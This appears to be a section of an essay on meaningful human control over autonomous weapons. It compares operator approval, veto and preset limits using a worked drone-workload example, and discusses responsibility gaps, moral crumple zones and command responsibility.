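Getting the right result isn't enough to show that an operator is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. In their example, a tennis fan goes to make coffee when Roger Federer is about to win the Wimbledon final. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving on match point and switches off the television, sure that he has won. In fact it had started to rain, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins this year's final too. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but the fan would have believed the same thing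 if Federer had lost, and so doesn't know who won.

Software can be right by the same kind of luck. Most of the wolf photographs used to train one program showed snow, so it learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. That person doesn't have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible, because they decided to drink before driving.

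This condition can fail even if everybody means well. Suppose engineers know that their software confuses buses with missile launchers, but assume that commanders will allow for it. The commanders accept that they are responsible, but overestimate the software because nobody trained them properly. Then nobody who understands the weakness expects to be held responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

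An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be unlawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an illegal attack controls that weapon, which is partly why the commander is guilty.

### An operator who approves and a commander who launches

When an operator approves targets that software has labelled as tanks, the arrangement passes the tracking condition if the operator studies each picture and would reject a bus. It fails if the operator would approve anything labelled a tank, even if the 20 targets approved so far were all real tanks. Someone watching couldn't tell which kind of operator they were seeing until the software labelled a bus as a tank.

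To meet the tracing condition, the operator must know when the software tends to go wrong, for instance when an object is half hidden, and treat each approval as their own decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions can feel less responsible for the consequences. An operator who thinks of pressing the button as a formality does not meet the condition, even though their name is on the approval.

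A commander might launch the radar-hunting munition into an area 20 kilometres across for half an hour. The munition can't respond to a hospital beside the radar, or to a ceasefire that begins ten minutes after launch. The commander can deal with the hospital by choosing an area without one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution for self-driving cars, which a city could put in separate lanes if the cars can't cope with cyclists. The ceasefire is harder to deal with, and the commander can at best keep the flight short.

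*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper about software agents, describes a similar problem, in which a system follows a person's immediate reasons perfectly but fails their more distant ones. A munition might destroy the radar that the commander wanted gone, and by doing so ruin the peace talks that the whole campaign was supposed to bring about.

Tracing looks easier for the commander, because one identifiable person chose the place, the time and the type of target. But that person also has to understand the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, lists what a general would need to assess before using one:

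- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and the civilians who may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer supervision
- whether staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether an enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge all this just because a procedure tells them to. In 2018 they thought robots attacking without supervision in unpredictable surroundings would also fail the tracking condition. They allowed that later weapons might meet it if armed forces trained commanders and used the weapons only for suitable operations.

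### Fifteen seconds for a forty-second job

An operator needs time to meet the two conditions, though neither mentions it. In an invented example, eight drones search an area for enemy vehicles, and artillery fires at the targets that one operator approves. Each drone proposes a target every two minutes, so the operator receives one every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. The operator needs 40 seconds to check each target properly by studying the picture, looking for civilians nearby and comparing the position with those of friendly troops.

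240 checks × 40 seconds = 9,600 seconds, or 160 minutes

Each drone needs 40 seconds of checking in every 120, a third of an operator's time. Eight drones therefore need 160 minutes of checking in every hour, about 2.7 times what one person can manage. Two drones take 67 percent of an operator's time, just below the rule-of-thumb limit of 70 percent for operator utilisation, and three take all of it. At two drones per operator, eight drones need four operators.

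Suppose also that 5 percent of the proposals, or 12 an hour, are wrong. For simplicity, suppose that a quick look catches no mistakes and a 40-second check catches them all, though that second assumption is generous given the evidence on automation bias. At 70 percent utilisation, one operator can do 63 of the 40-second checks an hour.

| Arrangement for eight drones | Correct attacks per hour | Mistaken attacks per hour |
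|---|---|---|
| One operator approves attacks and checks each one properly | 60 | 0 |
| One operator approves everything to keep up | 228 | 12 |
| One operator can veto attacks and checks as many as possible | 228 | 9 |
| Four operators approve attacks and check each one properly | 228 | 0 |

Real campaigns have also moved quickly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command software. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* counts about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds, and says that humans still authorised them. It also describes "a thousand decisions", the idea of a force identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour, which would give one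 person working alone 3.6 seconds per object.

These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a check, because many people shared the work in Iran and planners may have studied some targets for months. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly did what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Analysts need time to question a machine's recommendations, and the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that they must also know when to question them.

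### If a person must approve every attack

Scholars disagree about where in the targeting process humans must exercise control. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), Moyes and his co-author Heather Roff require deliberate judgement over each engagement, while Merel Ekelhof finds that control is spread over the whole process of choosing and attacking targets. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, agrees with Roff and Moyes and wants an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it starts.

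In the drone example, this rule has a large advantage. When the operator falls behind, the guns hold fire on the remaining targets. The force loses 168 correct attacks an hour, but the operator's workload does not cause any deaths.

A commander who sees those 168 targets escape will probably press the operator to go faster, and the rule doesn't prevent that. An operator who approves everything to keep up complies with the rule just as well as one who checks. Supporters can answer that the rule should also cover the conditions of approval, for example by limiting the number of drones per operator. That would work here, but it would require three more operators. A minimum time for each decision would take fewer resources but be much weaker, because an operator can wait 40 seconds without thinking about the target.

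Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a ban in disguise. It would rule out automatic missile defences, and it might also forbid a shell that releases several warheads, if each warhead counts as a separate attack. Supporters could exempt missile defences and adopt the legal meaning of an attack, which can include many strikes. Neither change weakens the case for approval in the drone example, because a parked truck will usually still be there in a minute.

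*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that if an AI system is more precise than people, a commander who insists on the slower human process accepts civilian deaths that the system could have avoided. Insisting on that process may ease the commander's conscience without helping the civilians. The argument is sound if the system is more precise where the commander wants to use it. But the paper describes the AI option as "less proven", so the commander has to weigh the promised reduction in harm against the chance that it will not happen.

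### If a veto is enough

With a veto, the operator still completes 63 checks an hour, but the other 177 attacks go ahead unchecked, and about nine of the 12 mistakes get through. These figures assume the operator has time to finish each check before the guns fire. If the operator has 30 seconds to object, as in the experiment with four simulated aircraft, they can't finish any checks.

Defenders of the veto can argue that the operator needn't check every target if the software shows the least certain ones first, but this depends on the software being uncertain about its mistakes. If all 12 mistakes were among the 63 least certain proposals, the operator could catch every one. But a program that has learned to identify wolves by the snow around them will be very confident that a husky in the snow is a wolf, so its worst mistakes may be at the bottom of the list.

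The operator could also stop all the guns after finding one mistake. This is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the software to detect its own errors. But confirming the first mistake takes 40 seconds, and the guns would fire at two or three more targets in that time unless the operator stopped them on suspicion and checked afterwards. An operator who knows headquarters will complain about a pause may hesitate to do that.

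The crew of a ship under missile attack can't wait for approval, but nobody in the drone example is in that position. There, having the operator veto attacks rather than approve them mostly allows more attacks per operator.

### If limits set beforehand are enough

Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people have to be in the policy loop.

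A weapon's hardware sets the outer limits on what it can do, since a drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building and a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The commander then chooses an area and a time. Staff set the target type, for example by requiring consistent readings from several sensors or by loading a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not attack.

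His main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still operating. Adding a camera would further narrow the range of possible mistakes.

In the drone example, this approach removes the queue because the software passes every match inside the limits straight to the guns. If good planning excluded nine of the 12 hourly mistakes, three would remain, fewer than with the veto. But nobody would be watching for those three, and the planners would need realistic tests to know how many mistakes actually remained.

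The length of the mission matters a great deal. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a target enters the area once every 10 hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

For a half-hour mission this is about 5 percent, and for a 10-hour mission about 63 percent. A wider area would raise both figures.

Any limit set before launch can fail if conditions change afterwards. A farmer who harvests at night because it's cooler can drive into the area, and the system won't respond to him. Wood replies that every weapon has this problem. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't be sure who is inside, and wind can carry a bullet off course. In his view, people control what they set in motion but not everything that follows, so someone who fires blindly into the air has control of the weapon but is using it in a criminally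 negligent way.

He also thinks the tracking condition is too strict. A thermostat keeps an office at 72°F even if a colleague with a medical condition is coming for a meeting and will become ill at that temperature. The thermostat can't respond to that reason to change the temperature, but its owner controls it and is to blame for forgetting to adjust it.

Wood's reply is convincing for short flights. An artillery shell lands about a minute after the gun fires, so the gunner's information is only about a minute older by then. A weapon that searches for hours acts on much older information, and its commander never saw the individual targets. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance and time. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that commanders are competent and act in good faith. His thermostat example also gives his critics a little support.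 He supposes that the owner might be able to change the setting only in the early morning, and that owner has less control than one who can change it at any time.

Wood's argument challenges the view that requiring an operator's approval is the safest option. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload their will onto. On his account, a commander who plans carefully and launches an unsupervised weapon has meaningful control, while an operator who defers to the software's list of targets has none, even if they press the button for every attack. That seems right about an operator with 15 seconds per target, but it is less fair as a general comparison because it compares a careful commander with a careless operator. A hurried commander can just as easily accept a search area that software suggests.

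Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the standard itself. They think "control" suggests micromanagement, and prefer a commander who states an intent, sets constraints and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the details to the machines. Many Western armies already lead junior officers this way, an approach they call mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible.

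The proposal is weakest where it compares machines with junior officers. A lieutenant who finds a school where the map showed a barracks is supposed to realise that the plan no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

Limits set beforehand can supplement approval rather than replace it. If a smaller area and a narrower target type cut the proposals from 240 an hour to 60, one operator would have time to check them all.

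### Blaming the nearest person

When supervision fails, people tend to blame the nearest operator, even if that person had only limited control over the failure (Elish, 2019). *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead of the driver.

The accident at Three Mile Island is one of her cases. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Operators had turned off the emergency pumps, but they had to infer the amount of cooling water from a separate tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also tolerated a clogging filter for weeks.

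Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old type.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

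Elish doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong. The safety driver, for instance, had been looking down shortly before the crash. Elish is also writing about public blame, which can differ from legal liability. In one of her cases, from the 1980s, a computerised machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation. The technicians who ran it escaped blame because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

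The operator with eight drones could easily be blamed for a mistaken strike. The log would show who approved it and at what second, but probably not who decided that one person could supervise eight drones. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with drone swarms in rescue work, gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a casualty's medical priority without any means of checking it. The Jerusalem Post expects the same for soldiers. Commanders may have been unable to foresee the mistake, the engineers finished their work years earlier, and governments rarely accept legal responsibility, so the last person in the chain is the easiest to blame.

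### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) examines four elements of the doctrine: a superior-subordinate relationship, what the commander knew or should have known, the duty to prevent or repress crimes, and causation. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control.

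In the drone example, the second element is easier to establish. An officer who gives one operator a new target every 15 seconds, when each check takes 40 seconds, should know that most targets will go unchecked. The officer can't claim to have relied on the operator's judgement.

It is harder to hold a commander responsible for unexpected errors. Justice in Conflict points out that learning software, misread sensors and malfunctions can make a weapon's behaviour so unpredictable that no commander meets the legal threshold for guilt. One reply is that commanders should answer for choosing to use a weapon nobody can predict. That reply is strong if the commander ignored warnings, but much weaker if the weapon had passed every test and failed in a way nobody had seen before.

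The doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate. Software can't commit a crime, and an operator who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank usually hasn't committed one. The officer who set up the impossible job may therefore never face criminal liability.

Military discipline can hold commanders responsible even when they were not at the controls. After the collision of the John S. McCain, the US Navy removed the vice admiral who commanded its Seventh Fleet, and the ship's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, although neither man was steering. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would be responsible for the harm its autonomous weapons do even if no individual had the intent that a crime requires. Victims could then get compensation without first proving anyone guilty.

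Discipline and compensation both depend on evidence. An investigator can trace a mistaken strike to the officer who caused the overload only if the records show how many drones each operator had, how quickly targets arrived, and who approved that arrangement.
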